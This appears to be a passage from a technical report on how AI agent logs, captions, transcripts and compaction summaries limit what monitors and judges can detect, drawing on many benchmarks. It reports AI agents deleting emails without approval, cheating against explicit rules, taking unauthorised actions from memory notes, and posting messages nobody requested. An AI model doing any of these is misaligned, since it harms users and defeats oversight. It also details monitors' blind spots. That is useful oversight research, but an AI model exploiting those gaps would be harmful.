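For sexual violations, the fully adapted audio model was clearly better than the transcript model, and their intervals don't overlap. For violence, the intervals overlap so much that there may be no difference. Most of the gain on sexual violations (0.066 out of 0.107) came from adapting the whole model, so replacing the transcript with audio alone would have achieved less than half of it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the audio model's advantage came from hearing tone and background sound, from avoiding transcription errors, or from fitting the platform's policies better. They also note that comparing the settings properly requires paired intervals, which they don't give.

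Another of their experiments suggests that better transcription doesn't guarantee better moderation. They trained two versions of the model with the same budget, one with more emphasis on transcription and the other with more on understanding sounds and answering questions about them. The first had a lower error rate on a multilingual transcription test (20.3% against 29.9%) but was worse at moderation, scoring 0.459 against 0.565 on sexual violations and 0.517 against 0.580 on violence.

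### Judges that receive the audio but don't use it

Other research found that model judges did better with text than with audio. In *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), people and models evaluated voice agents' replies, including how well the agents handled emotion and background sound. On non-verbal cues, the rank correlation between the model judges' evaluations and people's was close to zero when the models received raw audio, but often above 0.85 when they received transcripts with notes about the sounds, such as "laughs".

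Ordinary transcripts don't contain such notes, so this result isn't evidence in their favour. Someone, or some other software, has to detect the laugh before it can appear in the log. The result suggests that the judges had trouble getting a sound from the audio themselves but could reason about it once it was in words, so the notes made the information usable in the sense used earlier.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, looked more closely at where audio judges go wrong. They recorded the same sentence in two tones of voice, for example angry and sad, and wrote a suitable reply to each. The judge received one recording and both replies, and had to choose the one that suited the speaker's tone. The words were identical, so a judge that relied only on them would be right half the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, was right 55.2%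 of the time, or 65.3% when the prompt told it to concentrate on emotion and tone. With the same instruction, it was right 91.0% of the time when it received both recordings and had to match them to the replies.

Monitoring phone calls is harder than matching pairs, because the monitor gets one call at a time and has no second version in another tone to compare it with. A developer who tested an audio monitor only on pair matching would greatly overestimate how well it can monitor calls.

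Miller and colleagues then tested the two component skills separately by asking each judge to name the speaker's emotion and to choose a reply when the prompt stated the emotion in words. On items where Gemini 3 Pro passed both tests, it still chose the wrong reply from the audio 26% of the time. The figure was 51% for DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open model. GPT-4o more often failed by misidentifying the emotion.

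People's median accuracy on the single sentences was 63%, so Gemini's 65.3% was about as good as a typical listener's. But in longer conversations, where the judge had to work out which event had made the user frustrated, people were right about 90% of the time, while no model exceeded 55% when judging one conversation at a time. Most of the speech was synthetic, although repeating the single-sentence test with human recordings gave very similar patterns of failure. Newer models have replaced Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o and may do better.

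Together with *MTalk-Bench*, the audit suggests splitting the monitor's work between two models. An audio model would first answer specific questions about each call, such as whether the caller sounded distressed or someone else was prompting them, and write the answers into the log. A text judge would then assess the annotated transcript. This could help with judges like Gemini 3 Pro, which often identify a cue and then fail to act on it, but not with those that miss the cue. Like the ledger of bank transfers, the annotations would cover only the questions someone thought to ask, so a reviewer with a new question would still need the recording.

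## Screen and image agents overseen through captions, screenshots and page text

A computer-use agent uses the same windows, menus and buttons as a person. At each step, its harness sends the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both. The tree, designed for screen readers, is a text outline of the elements on the screen, with details such as each element's role, name and state. The model returns an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates, and the harness carries it out and captures the screen again.

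A reviewer needs to know whether the model received captions, screenshots or page text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) collected runs from four web agents, one of which used a text-only model, and excluded that agent from a set of visual tasks. One such task was to buy the television with the widest bezel, and text about a page doesn't show how wide a bezel is. In ordinary use, nobody may think to exclude a text-only agent, and any screenshots in its log would then be images it never received.

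### What each kind of log leaves out

The shortest log of a screen agent lists only its actions, and a click at (325, 364) means little without a screenshot. Even with one, the coordinates can mislead. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges that can inspect the software after a run, includes the log of an agent that moved an image to the right side of a slide. Each action appears twice, once as the model wrote it and once as the harness executed it, and the executed coordinates are 1.5 times the model's. The harness probably shrank the 1920 × 1080 screen to two-thirds of its width and height for the model, then scaled the model's coordinates back up. The model's click at (325, 364) therefore landed at (487, 546), close to the centre of the image. A reviewer who plots the model's coordinates on a full-size screenshot will put the click outside the image and conclude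 that the agent missed it.

An accessibility tree keeps the words on a screen but drops colours, pictures and much of the layout. In the slide example, the tree lists the image as "Picture 3", so a reader can tell that it moved but not what it depicts. Shi and colleagues also warn their judges that names in a tree may be the application's internal labels, so a file can appear under a different name from the one the user knows.

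A tree can also contain evidence that a screenshot lacks. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for gathering evidence on whether an agent completed its task, describes a shopping run whose final screenshot showed cheap shoes. The tree showed that the page was a keyword search rather than the category page, and that it included prices above the limit. A tree would be little help with the error in another run, on a desktop, because it outlines menus and buttons rather than the contents of a picture. Every judge in that run passed the finished export, although a preview frame showed text at the top of the picture instead of in the centre.

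A single frame also leaves out the steps that led to it. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a phone agent's final answer about a nearby park read well, but a map 18 steps before the end had shown a closer park than the one it chose. Two of three judges missed this.

### Resized images, cut trees and frames without a clear time

Harnesses alter this evidence again before a judge reads it. Shrinking a screenshot removes small text first. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on long desktop recordings, gave some judges every screenshot of a run in one request and shrank each to 512 × 332 pixels to make them fit. At that width, a full high-definition screenshot keeps less than a tenth of its pixels, and letters 15 pixels tall shrink to 4. The *VeriCUA* verifier works with images up to 1,288 pixels on the long side and can enlarge a region.

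A judge with a smaller image than the agent had may miss a digit that the agent read correctly, or a warning that the agent ignored. When the agent had the smaller image, as with the pharmacy's photograph of a prescription, the judge may expect it to have read text that was illegible at that size. The judge can't tell from the archived screenshot which case applies unless the log also gives the size of the image the model received.

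Trees can be very long, so *VeriCUA* shortens them in two stages. The harness first writes one line per element, with its role, name and up to ten properties, such as its value or whether a box is ticked. It drops elements that have neither a name nor any of these properties, and cuts names at 110 characters, so an error message can appear in the shortened tree without the clause that explains the error. When the verifier reads a tree, it gets at most 150 lines and a note of how many the harness left out. A search within one tree returns at most 40 matching lines, and a search of the whole run returns only the first match in each of up to 12 steps.

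In *AJ-Bench*, the harness may keep only the first part of a long tree and add a warning that the rest is missing. Under its instructions, the judge must assume nothing about the missing part and look for it in the running software or at another step. Without the warning, a reader would take an element's absence from the tree as proof that it wasn't on the screen. Someone reading a stored log months later can't check the running software, and also needs to know whether the agent's own tree was cut at the same place. For web research tasks, Shi and colleagues have a model summarise long pages before the judge reads them, and the summary may also omit the relevant sentence.

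A less obvious problem is that reviewers often can't tell from a numbered series of screenshots whether each was taken before or after its action. A screenshot taken before a click shows what the agent was looking at, while one taken afterwards shows what the click did, and recordings differ in which they use. Suppose the pharmacy agent submits refills through ordering software, and the last frame shows a completed form with the pointer over "Submit". If the harness took that frame before the click, it is no evidence that the order went through. A reviewer who wrongly assumes that each frame was taken after its action will also attribute every change on the screen to the action after the one that caused it.

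Sun and colleagues deal with this by stating the convention for each set of recordings. In their system, a frame taken after an action counts as evidence of its result. A frame taken before the action counts only as evidence of intent, like the agent's own claim to have finished, and neither can establish success by itself. One set they used, OSReward, consists entirely of frames taken before each action. Recordings of this kind don't show the result of the last action unless the harness captures one more frame.

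Many judges also receive only some of the frames. Among the judges Sun and colleagues used for comparison, one read the last three frames, another up to six including the first and last, and a third up to eight. Any of these samples could miss a map from 18 steps before the end. Giving one judge more of the final frames improved its accuracy on difficult runs but made little difference over the full set. In *AgentHorizon*, some judges received four consecutive frames merged into a 2 × 2 picture, which keeps every frame but leaves the judge to work out the order.

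Even a log that includes every screenshot omits what happened between them. An error message may appear and fade before the next capture, so the agent doesn't see it either. The log then accurately shows what the agent saw, but an investigator can't use it to find out why the software failed.

### Captions written before anyone knows the question

The writer of a caption must guess which details will matter, because readers' questions come later. "The agent has filled in the order form" accurately describes the pharmacy's screen and is enough for following the agent's progress, but it doesn't record whether the quantity was 30 or 300. A better captioning model can mention more, but a screen contains far more details than a caption has room for, and incidents often depend on one that seemed unimportant at the time. If the agent's own model writes the caption, it may also repeat the agent's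 mistake. A caption by the reimbursement agent, which misread a grade B as an A, would probably have repeated the error.

*OmniMemBench* (2026) compares stored captions with stored originals. It tests whether AI systems can answer questions about images, sound and video from earlier conversations with invented characters. It tests memory rather than oversight, but a memory system, like a harness that writes logs, has to select what to keep before the question is asked. The benchmark has 2,719 questions at its basic length, excluding those that a model could answer from the conversation text alone. *OmniMemBench* ran four memory systems twice, once with captions and once with the original media. A judge model scored most answers 1, 0.5 or 0, and the table shows the averages.

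| Memory system | Captions | Original media |
|---|---|---|
| MultimodalRAG | 0.603 | 0.476 |
| UniversalRAG | 0.528 | 0.466 |
| AUGUSTUS | 0.520 | 0.464 |
| NeuralGraph | 0.452 | 0.376 |

Every system did worse with the original sounds and pictures than with captions, mainly because the systems have to search. They retrieve about ten stored items per question, and a written question is harder to match to a sound or picture than to a caption. The gap was widest, at 0.22 to 0.30, on questions that depended on finding one specific fact. The originals did better only on questions the system should decline for lack of evidence, and a system that finds little will tend to do well on those.

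The result partly reverses when there is no search. On a subset of 1,453 questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.698 with the entire history and all the original media, against 0.594 when it answered from retrieved captions. The entire history also gave it more of the conversation, so the gain isn't all due to the media. Retrieved captions were still much better for single facts, at 0.980 against 0.784. Two Qwen models given the full history with original media scored only 0.473 and 0.400, so the benefit of the originals depends on how well the model can use them.

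In one failure from the benchmark, the stored captions described some music as blues-style but left out the reggae-fusion rhythm and male singer that the question was about. In another, a search of the original media returned items about reverb in general and missed the right recording, which the caption search had found. In a third, the system retrieved the right image, but the answering model described a purple flagpole as grey. Someone who still has the originals can search again or use a better model, but can't recover the missing rhythm from the caption alone.

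The benchmark probably overstates how well captions work. Most of its questions were written from detailed descriptions of each file, so they cover things that had already been put into words. An investigator is more likely to ask about something nobody noticed. *OmniMemBench* suggests compact indexes that keep access to the original media, and the same arrangement would suit a log. Reviewers could use captions to find the right screenshot, then answer the question from the screenshot.

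### The same judge with a screenshot, a tree or a caption

*AgentRewardBench* tests how much a log's format matters by varying the format while keeping the judge the same, using 1,302 runs by web agents. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and decided whether each run had succeeded, risked unwanted side effects or got stuck repeating steps. Lù and colleagues then compared model judges' verdicts with the experts'.

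In one comparison, GPT-4o judged whether an agent's run had succeeded from the agent's thoughts and actions and the final screen, given either as a screenshot or as a caption that GPT-4o had written. Experts agreed with 67.6% of its success verdicts when it was given screenshots and 67.7% when it was given captions. On visual tasks, however, they agreed with 61.2% for screenshots and 56.0% for captions, while on complex office workflows they agreed with 59.3% for screenshots and 66.7% for captions. These differences may be partly chance, since each group of tasks is much smaller than the whole set, but if the loss on visual tasks is real, the overall average hides it.

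In another comparison, the smaller GPT-4o mini judged runs after receiving the final screen as a tree, as a screenshot, in both forms or not at all. In the table, "Precision" is the percentage of runs the judge called successful that the experts also called successful. The other columns give the percentage of successes, side effects and repetitive runs that the judge found.

| Final screen | Precision on success | Successes found | Side effects found | Repetition found |
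|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and screenshot | 62.1 | 81.7 | 31.9 | 16.8 |
| Tree only | 61.5 | 86.1 | 70.8 | 46.4 |
| Screenshot only | 64.5 | 78.3 | 31.9 | 18.5 |
| Neither | 60.7 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 59.1 |

Seeing the final screen helped the judge only slightly in assessing success, so it must have based most of its verdicts on the record of the agent's steps. It did better on side effects and repetition without any view of the screen, evidently because a screenshot made it less willing to flag anything. Fewer flags for side effects had some benefit, since only about 7% of them were correct in any condition, and the judge raised more than twice as many without a view of the screen as with a screenshot. The loss is clearer for repetition, where 78% of the judge's flags were correct even without a view of the screen. If an agent clicks the same dead button ten times, the repetition is visible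 in its list of actions. These are old models, and a current judge might handle the extra evidence better.

Sun and colleagues ran their verifier on recorded web tasks with screenshots, trees or both. It was 80.0% accurate with screenshots alone or with both, and 76.7% accurate with trees alone. Accuracy is misleading here, because when the verifier can't settle a run from the evidence, it falls back on a model's first impression. It could settle only 33% of runs with screenshots alone, compared with 75% with both. With trees alone it could settle 85%, but it was wrong more often. An auditor who has to justify a verdict would therefore want both, even though screenshots alone were just as accurate.

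None of three simpler judges in the same study lost more than one percentage point when given trees without screenshots, and one improved by about two. This may not carry over to design software or photographs, because web pages consist largely of text. Shi and colleagues found that the best format varied even among office programs. Their judges did best with screenshots on word-processing tasks and with both formats on spreadsheets. On slides, they did about equally well with trees alone or both formats. These results are weak evidence about stored logs, because they come from only 24 to 42 runs per program and the judges could also operate the software.

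### Long recordings and judges that choose what to open

These comparisons mostly involve short web tasks. *AgentHorizon* has 1,373 judging tasks taken from 166 hours of recordings on Windows, macOS and Linux, with a median length of 121 steps. The recordings show professional annotators rather than agents. The annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when matched with its own instruction and as a failure when matched with the other, even though it shows competent work throughout. After review, 523 successes and 850 failures remained.

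One of the failures is a 115-step recording in the graphics programs Inkscape and GIMP. The task was to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it and exporting the finished design. A summary such as "drew the shape, changed its colour, exported the logo" would be true of both this recording and a correct one. The list of actions might not reveal the error either, since the same mouse drag can draw either shape, depending on the tool's settings. The error is obvious in the picture.

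Lù and colleagues compared two ways of reading these recordings. A direct judge received every frame in one request, at reduced size, while an agentic judge received the recording as files and selected which frames to open. The scores below are for the 528 hardest tasks, except in the last column, which covers all the tasks. Each score is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

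| Judge model | Direct | Agentic | Frames opened per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

GPT-5.5 had the best score of any judge, 80.9%, after opening about a tenth as many frames as a typical recording contains. Qwen did better when it received the whole recording, even though the frames were merged in groups of four. Gemma opened one frame on average, the minimum the prompt asked for, and did slightly worse than guessing. Choosing frames seems to help a model that picks the relevant ones and hurt one that stops too soon, but the comparison can't establish this because the two methods also differ in image size and in the harness around the judge. The harness alone can matter a lot, since agentic Qwen scored 70.4%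 in one and 51.2% in another.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how many failures each model accepts, which matters when monitoring agents. Direct Qwen scored only about three points below agentic GPT-5.5, but it accepted 38.5% of the failures, while GPT-5.5 accepted 10%. GPT-5.5's strictness also led it to reject 28% of the successes.

All of these judges worked from the same stored recordings, so the scores reflect how well they used the record rather than what it had lost. A smaller experiment in the same paper removed parts of the record. With the instruction and the action log but no screenshots, a judge scored 57.7% and accepted 181 of 273 failures. With the instruction and only the final screenshot, it scored 49.1%, no better than chance. Lù and colleagues give no matching score for the complete record, so we don't know how much removing these parts lowered the score. Still, neither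 partial log would be much use for catching mistakes like the pentagon.

Unrequested side effects were the hardest failures to identify. Over the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected the run and correctly identified the problem as a side effect in 24% of such cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 12%. In one case, Opus passed a recording in which the agent sent a project update to an organisation-wide channel, which the user had not requested. The agent had finished the requested work, so a judge that checked only for the expected result would have missed the problem. Newer models may do better, but they will still need a record of where the message went.

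## Tool logs and shortened context in text agents

A text agent's inputs are already words, so its harness could log them exactly. But harnesses often log less than the model reads, and they also change what it reads during a run.

### What a list of tool calls leaves out

The simplest log of a text agent lists the tools it called and the arguments it gave them. It omits the tools' outputs, such as file contents, search results and error messages, which make up most of what the agent reads and lead to its next step. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a software engineering agent.

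When a log omits tool outputs, a proper action and an improper one can look the same. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) describes two runs in which a banking agent made the same three calls to read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In one run, the account number belonged to a supplier in the user's transaction history. In the other, it appeared only in the text of an email. A list of calls includes the account number in both cases but not where the agent got it.

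Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that uses the tool outputs to flag only payments to accounts missing from the user's records. Compared with flagging every payment, the rule cut false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless runs, but the share of harmful runs flagged fell from 79% to 70%.

A log that contains every tool output can still mislead a reviewer if the agent could no longer see some of those outputs when it acted. Long outputs fill up the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, so many harnesses remove old ones. One method keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent output and replaces older output with a note that it was cleared. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar feature for developers. Suppose the pharmacy agent looks up a drug interaction early in a long run and gets a warning, but the harness clears the result before the agent places the order. A reviewer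 with the complete outputs will think the agent ignored a warning it could still read, unless the log also shows when the harness removed it.

### Two histories of one run

Compaction replaces old context with a summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. When the number of tokens in the context reaches a threshold, typically 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts a model to summarise the work so far, then starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also carry over the latest turns word for word. When the new context fills up, the harness compacts again, so the second summary is partly a summary of the first.

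The agent now acts on the summary and whatever follows it. The full transcript, if the harness kept it, is a separate history of the run.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the context into a summary, and the agent received a scripted user message to carry on. In one session, the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. The agent then deleted ten emails without approval.

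A reviewer needs both the full transcript of that session and the later context to discover that a clear instruction disappeared in compaction, which means the developer should start by fixing the harness. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will conclude that the agent disobeyed the instruction, and one who reads only the later context will see it doing what its summary described.

Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. It was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries, so in 47 sessions the agent had lost the instruction but happened to delete nothing. A review that starts only after harm would miss all 47. When the user repeated the instruction just after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

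Sometimes a reviewer can't read the second history at all. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, the company's server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state forward and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI documentation quoted in a forum post, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, adds that one version of the service keeps users' messages word for word and replaces the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with the encrypted item. This preserves the user's instructions, but a reviewer still can't check what the agent retained from a document it read earlier.

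### How many instructions survive

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia of Google cite a finding that compactors kept on average only 17% of user constraints. The figure comes from the same paper by Wang and colleagues. They wrote 15 instructions about how to carry out a task, inserted them one at a time into the first user message of a long history, and compacted the history. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted version still contained the instruction.

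Retention varied widely around the average. Two methods that cut text without summarising it kept almost none of the instructions, while GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the material. The test was harsh in some respects because Wang and colleagues made many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics, an average of 128 in the chat setting. A single instruction at the start of such a history is easy to lose. But even the best method kept only 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in reports of software problems.

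Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real coding sessions. Of 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, 81% were still in the next summary. But more than a third of these constraints described what to build, and the summaries lost only 6.2% of those. They lost 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. These two groups are closer to what Wang and colleagues tested, so it is fairer to compare their 17% retention with the roughly 64% retained here. The gap is still large, and the studies differ in too many ways to say whether better models or more natural conversations account for it.

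Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist. Models varied greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out 2.73.

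The cheating began before the first compaction, so losing the rules doesn't explain it. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a missing rule caused a violation without checking which came first.

Task scores barely reflect these losses. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores hardly changed when the harness compacted more often, probably because an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but not what the user told it to avoid. Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full context to a file before each compaction. This didn't improve scores, so a developer who cares only about performance has no reason to keep the file, although a reviewer would want it.

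Compaction seems to put local rules at greater risk than general ones. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, reports that its effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies than for hard safety norms. A monitor may be able to apply the rule against helping someone make a weapon even if the log omits it, but is unlikely to apply one pharmacy's rule requiring a call to the doctor before a certain refill unless the log includes it.

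The best-tested remedy, often called pinning, is to leave constraints out of the summary and attach them to it unchanged. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list any constraints, and the list contained 90–95% of them. With the list attached, a model choosing between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it chose the first 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. Chen reports that pinning reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens. A pinned list would also help reviewers, because it records which instructions the agent still had when it acted.

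Another option is masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder and leaves the user's instructions and the agent's own messages alone. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that masking matched summarisation on software tasks and was usually a little cheaper. With Qwen3-Coder, for example, the agent solved 54.8% of problems at $0.61 each with masking, and 53.8% at $0.64 with summaries. Shah and Kathrotia infer that rewriting the context, rather than shortening it, causes constraints to disappear.

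This goes further than the evidence. Lindenbauer and colleagues measured solved problems and cost, and their harness always kept the original task prompt, so neither method could have lost a rule stated there. In Wang and colleagues' test, keeping only the five latest turns, without rewriting them, lost almost every constraint. Preserving constraints depends on whether the harness keeps the user's messages, which it does under masking.

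### Memories without their limits

Many agents also keep a memory from one conversation to the next. In a step called consolidation, a model picks out facts, preferences and rules from past conversations and stores them as short notes. A note may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The user lives in Seattle". The agent may update the address in the user's profile if the user said this, but it should ask first if it read the claim in someone else's report. Consolidation can produce the same note in both cases.

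Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a claim directly, and in the other, the claim came from a source that didn't authorise the agent to act on it. They tested seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, and in 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than their source had. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the unauthorised claims, so it had no chance to make the mistake.

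The 48 combinations show how widespread the problem is but not how often it occurs. On average, the models omitted 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% without the necessary limits and 8.2% with them. So when a model stored such a claim, it dropped the limits about two times in three.

Agents that received notes without limits took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. They took the same action in 49.4% of the matching cases where the user had authorised it, so they evidently couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart. A reviewer with only the note couldn't either, and would probably think the agent had good reason to change the address. Mentioning the source in the note's wording reduced the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%, while attaching a separate label for its authority reduced it to 5.8%. In a test of the whole process with automatically assigned labels, forbidden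 actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agent completed as many permitted tasks as before.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents which repeatedly condensed past runs into general lessons could also lose the conditions under which a lesson applied. Some did worse than they had with no memory. A reviewer can trace such an error only if the log links each lesson to the messages it came from and keeps the lesson's earlier versions.

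### Deleted text that still affects decisions

A saved request may not be the whole model input, even if it contains every word the harness sent. A server can keep the results of earlier computation in a key–value (KV) cache to avoid processing the same text twice. If the application rejects an agent's attempt and the harness deletes the messages from it, the deleted text can still influence the model if the session keeps its old cache.

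Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this on seven models that anyone can download. In each case, a rejected step had named a document recipient that the task didn't allow, and the agent later had to decide where to send the document. They compared runs in which the new text was identical but the cache was either left over from the rejected step or rebuilt without it. With the leftover cache, the agent chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, the same cases in which it chose wrongly when the deleted text was still in the prompt. It never chose the wrong recipient with a rebuilt cache.

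Two of the models went wrong in all nine of their cases and three in none, so the total doesn't predict how often other agents would go wrong. The problem also occurs only when a session keeps its cache after the deletion. Some widely used servers avoid it by reusing cached results only when they match the text of the new request. Zhang and Yang list what commercial providers do as unknown.

Where the problem does occur, the log doesn't show it. Zhang and Yang reproduced it with the rollback function of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, after checking that LangGraph had removed the rejected step from its stored history. A reviewer would find a correct deletion, a clean request and a decision with no visible cause. To investigate, they would need to know which cache the server had used.

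### Missing approvals and times

Whether an action was acceptable often depends on who approved it and when. Kekatos and colleagues replayed logs from three public collections of agent runs through software that checks rules about the order of events, such as "a deletion requires an earlier approval". They found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. None of the logs had timestamps.

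There were so few approvals to find that the rules amounted to flagging every action of a risky type. On AgentDojo, five general rules together flagged 70.1% of the runs in which an attack succeeded. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In banking tasks, where making payments is much of the job, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

Without timestamps, a monitor can't apply any rule with a time limit. If a customer's consent to share data lasts 24 hours, an agent may share the data 12 hours later but not 48 hours later. A log that gives only the order of events looks the same in both cases.

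These collections are designed to test agents' security, so we can't use them to estimate how often commercial logs contain approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody has an opportunity to approve a proposed action, and a field for approvals would be empty.

Kekatos and colleagues also examined τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs, the user gave permission in conversation before the change, but none of the agents' 26 tools recorded it. A log of tool calls would therefore omit all of these approvals, and a reviewer reading it couldn't tell those runs from ones in which the agent had never asked.

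### Recording every transfer of state

Shah and Kathrotia treat all of these losses as failures in moving information between four places: the model's context, the transcript of the run, long-term memory and the outside environment. They built software that writes a record for each of eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, consolidation, rollback and handing work to another agent. The record of a compaction, for example, lists which constraints the summary kept and which it dropped, and points to the full transcript.

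They tested it on 240 runs, half of them harmless and half with a planted fault. There were six types of fault, with 20 runs each, including constraints lost in compaction, memories that had lost their limits, approvals reused after a rollback, and caches left over on the server.

| What the log contained | Faulty runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
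| Standard tracing | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% |
| Transfer records, fixed and model checks | 98.3% | 0% |

Standard tracing (OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording a program's steps) kept no lasting record of approvals, so it raised false alarms on approved actions. The fixed checks on transfer records, which compare things like identifiers before and after a transfer, missed only constraints that a summary had lost through paraphrase. A model could catch most of these by checking the summary against the pinned list. The transfer records also made faults easier to trace to the step where they began, and they added little delay or storage.

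Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records that catch them, so a high score was likely. Their software logs a field that reveals each type of fault, but real agents will also fail in ways that nobody has designed a field for. The low score for tool calls also depends on the choice of faults, because many occurred inside the harness and don't appear in a list of tool calls. The list would have been more useful if the faults had been actions such as deleting the wrong files.

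The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 120 harmless runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, that rate produced 198 false alarms, more than twice the number of harmful runs the monitor caught.

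## Robots and vehicles that keep only part of their sensor data

A robot or automated vehicle needs much more storage than a text agent to log its model input. Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, estimated in 2016 that a self-driving car would generate about 4,000 gigabytes of data a day. The total could be much higher without compression. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had eleven cameras for its driving system, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. If each had produced uncompressed full high-definition colour images 30 times a second, together they would have generated 4,000 gigabytes in just over half an hour. The car also had eight radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Robots with arms may also measure joint positions and forces hundreds of times a second.

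### Rolling buffers, triggers and object lists

Vehicles often deal with this by keeping the latest readings in a rolling buffer, a block of memory in which each new reading replaces the oldest. When an event triggers the recorder, it copies the buffer to permanent storage. This has to work even if a crash cuts the car's power. In NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road safety regulator, manufacturers object that longer recordings require more permanent memory and larger capacitors to keep the recorder running while it copies.

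The trigger determines which events leave a record. US crash recorders respond when a physical event passes a set threshold, or when an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Hitting a pedestrian may do neither, because a pedestrian is much lighter than a car. A recorder triggered only by deceleration might have missed the fatal Tempe crash, in which the airbags didn't deploy. The car's restraint system counted a loss of 7 mph within one second as sudden deceleration, but the car was travelling at 39 mph just before the impact and still at 37 mph 0.7 seconds after it. The system did tighten the driver's seat belt a second later, because further contact with the pedestrian shook the car as if it were leaving the road.

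A near miss is even less likely to leave a record, since a swerve that avoids a collision may not trigger a recording. In May 2026, the UN working group on vehicle recorders was still trying to clarify what should count as a near miss, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

A vehicle can also save space by storing its software's conclusions instead of the sensor data. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a position, a speed and often a predicted path. A separate program plans the vehicle's movements from this list, so the list is that program's actual input, as the transcript is for the language model in a pipeline voice agent. But someone who has only the list can't tell whether the road was empty or the software missed a person.

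Some vehicles then upload the recording to the manufacturer and allow the local copy to be overwritten. After that, an investigator may depend on the manufacturer to keep the recording and find it.

### What three kinds of recorder capture

| Recorder | What it captures | What it shows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash event data recorder | Speed, braking, throttle and similar data around a crash | What the car did | In nearly all new US cars, with longer recordings due from 2028 |
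| UN data storage system for automated driving | Who or what was driving and, in the newer version, images | What the system did and part of what it could have perceived | New version adopted but not yet in force |
| Ethical black box | Sensor data, movements and control decisions | What the robot perceived, decided and did | Draft standard |

NHTSA's original 2006 rule for crash recorders required data from the five seconds before a crash, at two readings a second. A car at 45 mph travels 33 feet between readings. A 2022 study for NHTSA found that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres at junctions or when a car left the road. In December 2024, the agency therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, which gives about 200 readings of each quantity instead of about ten.

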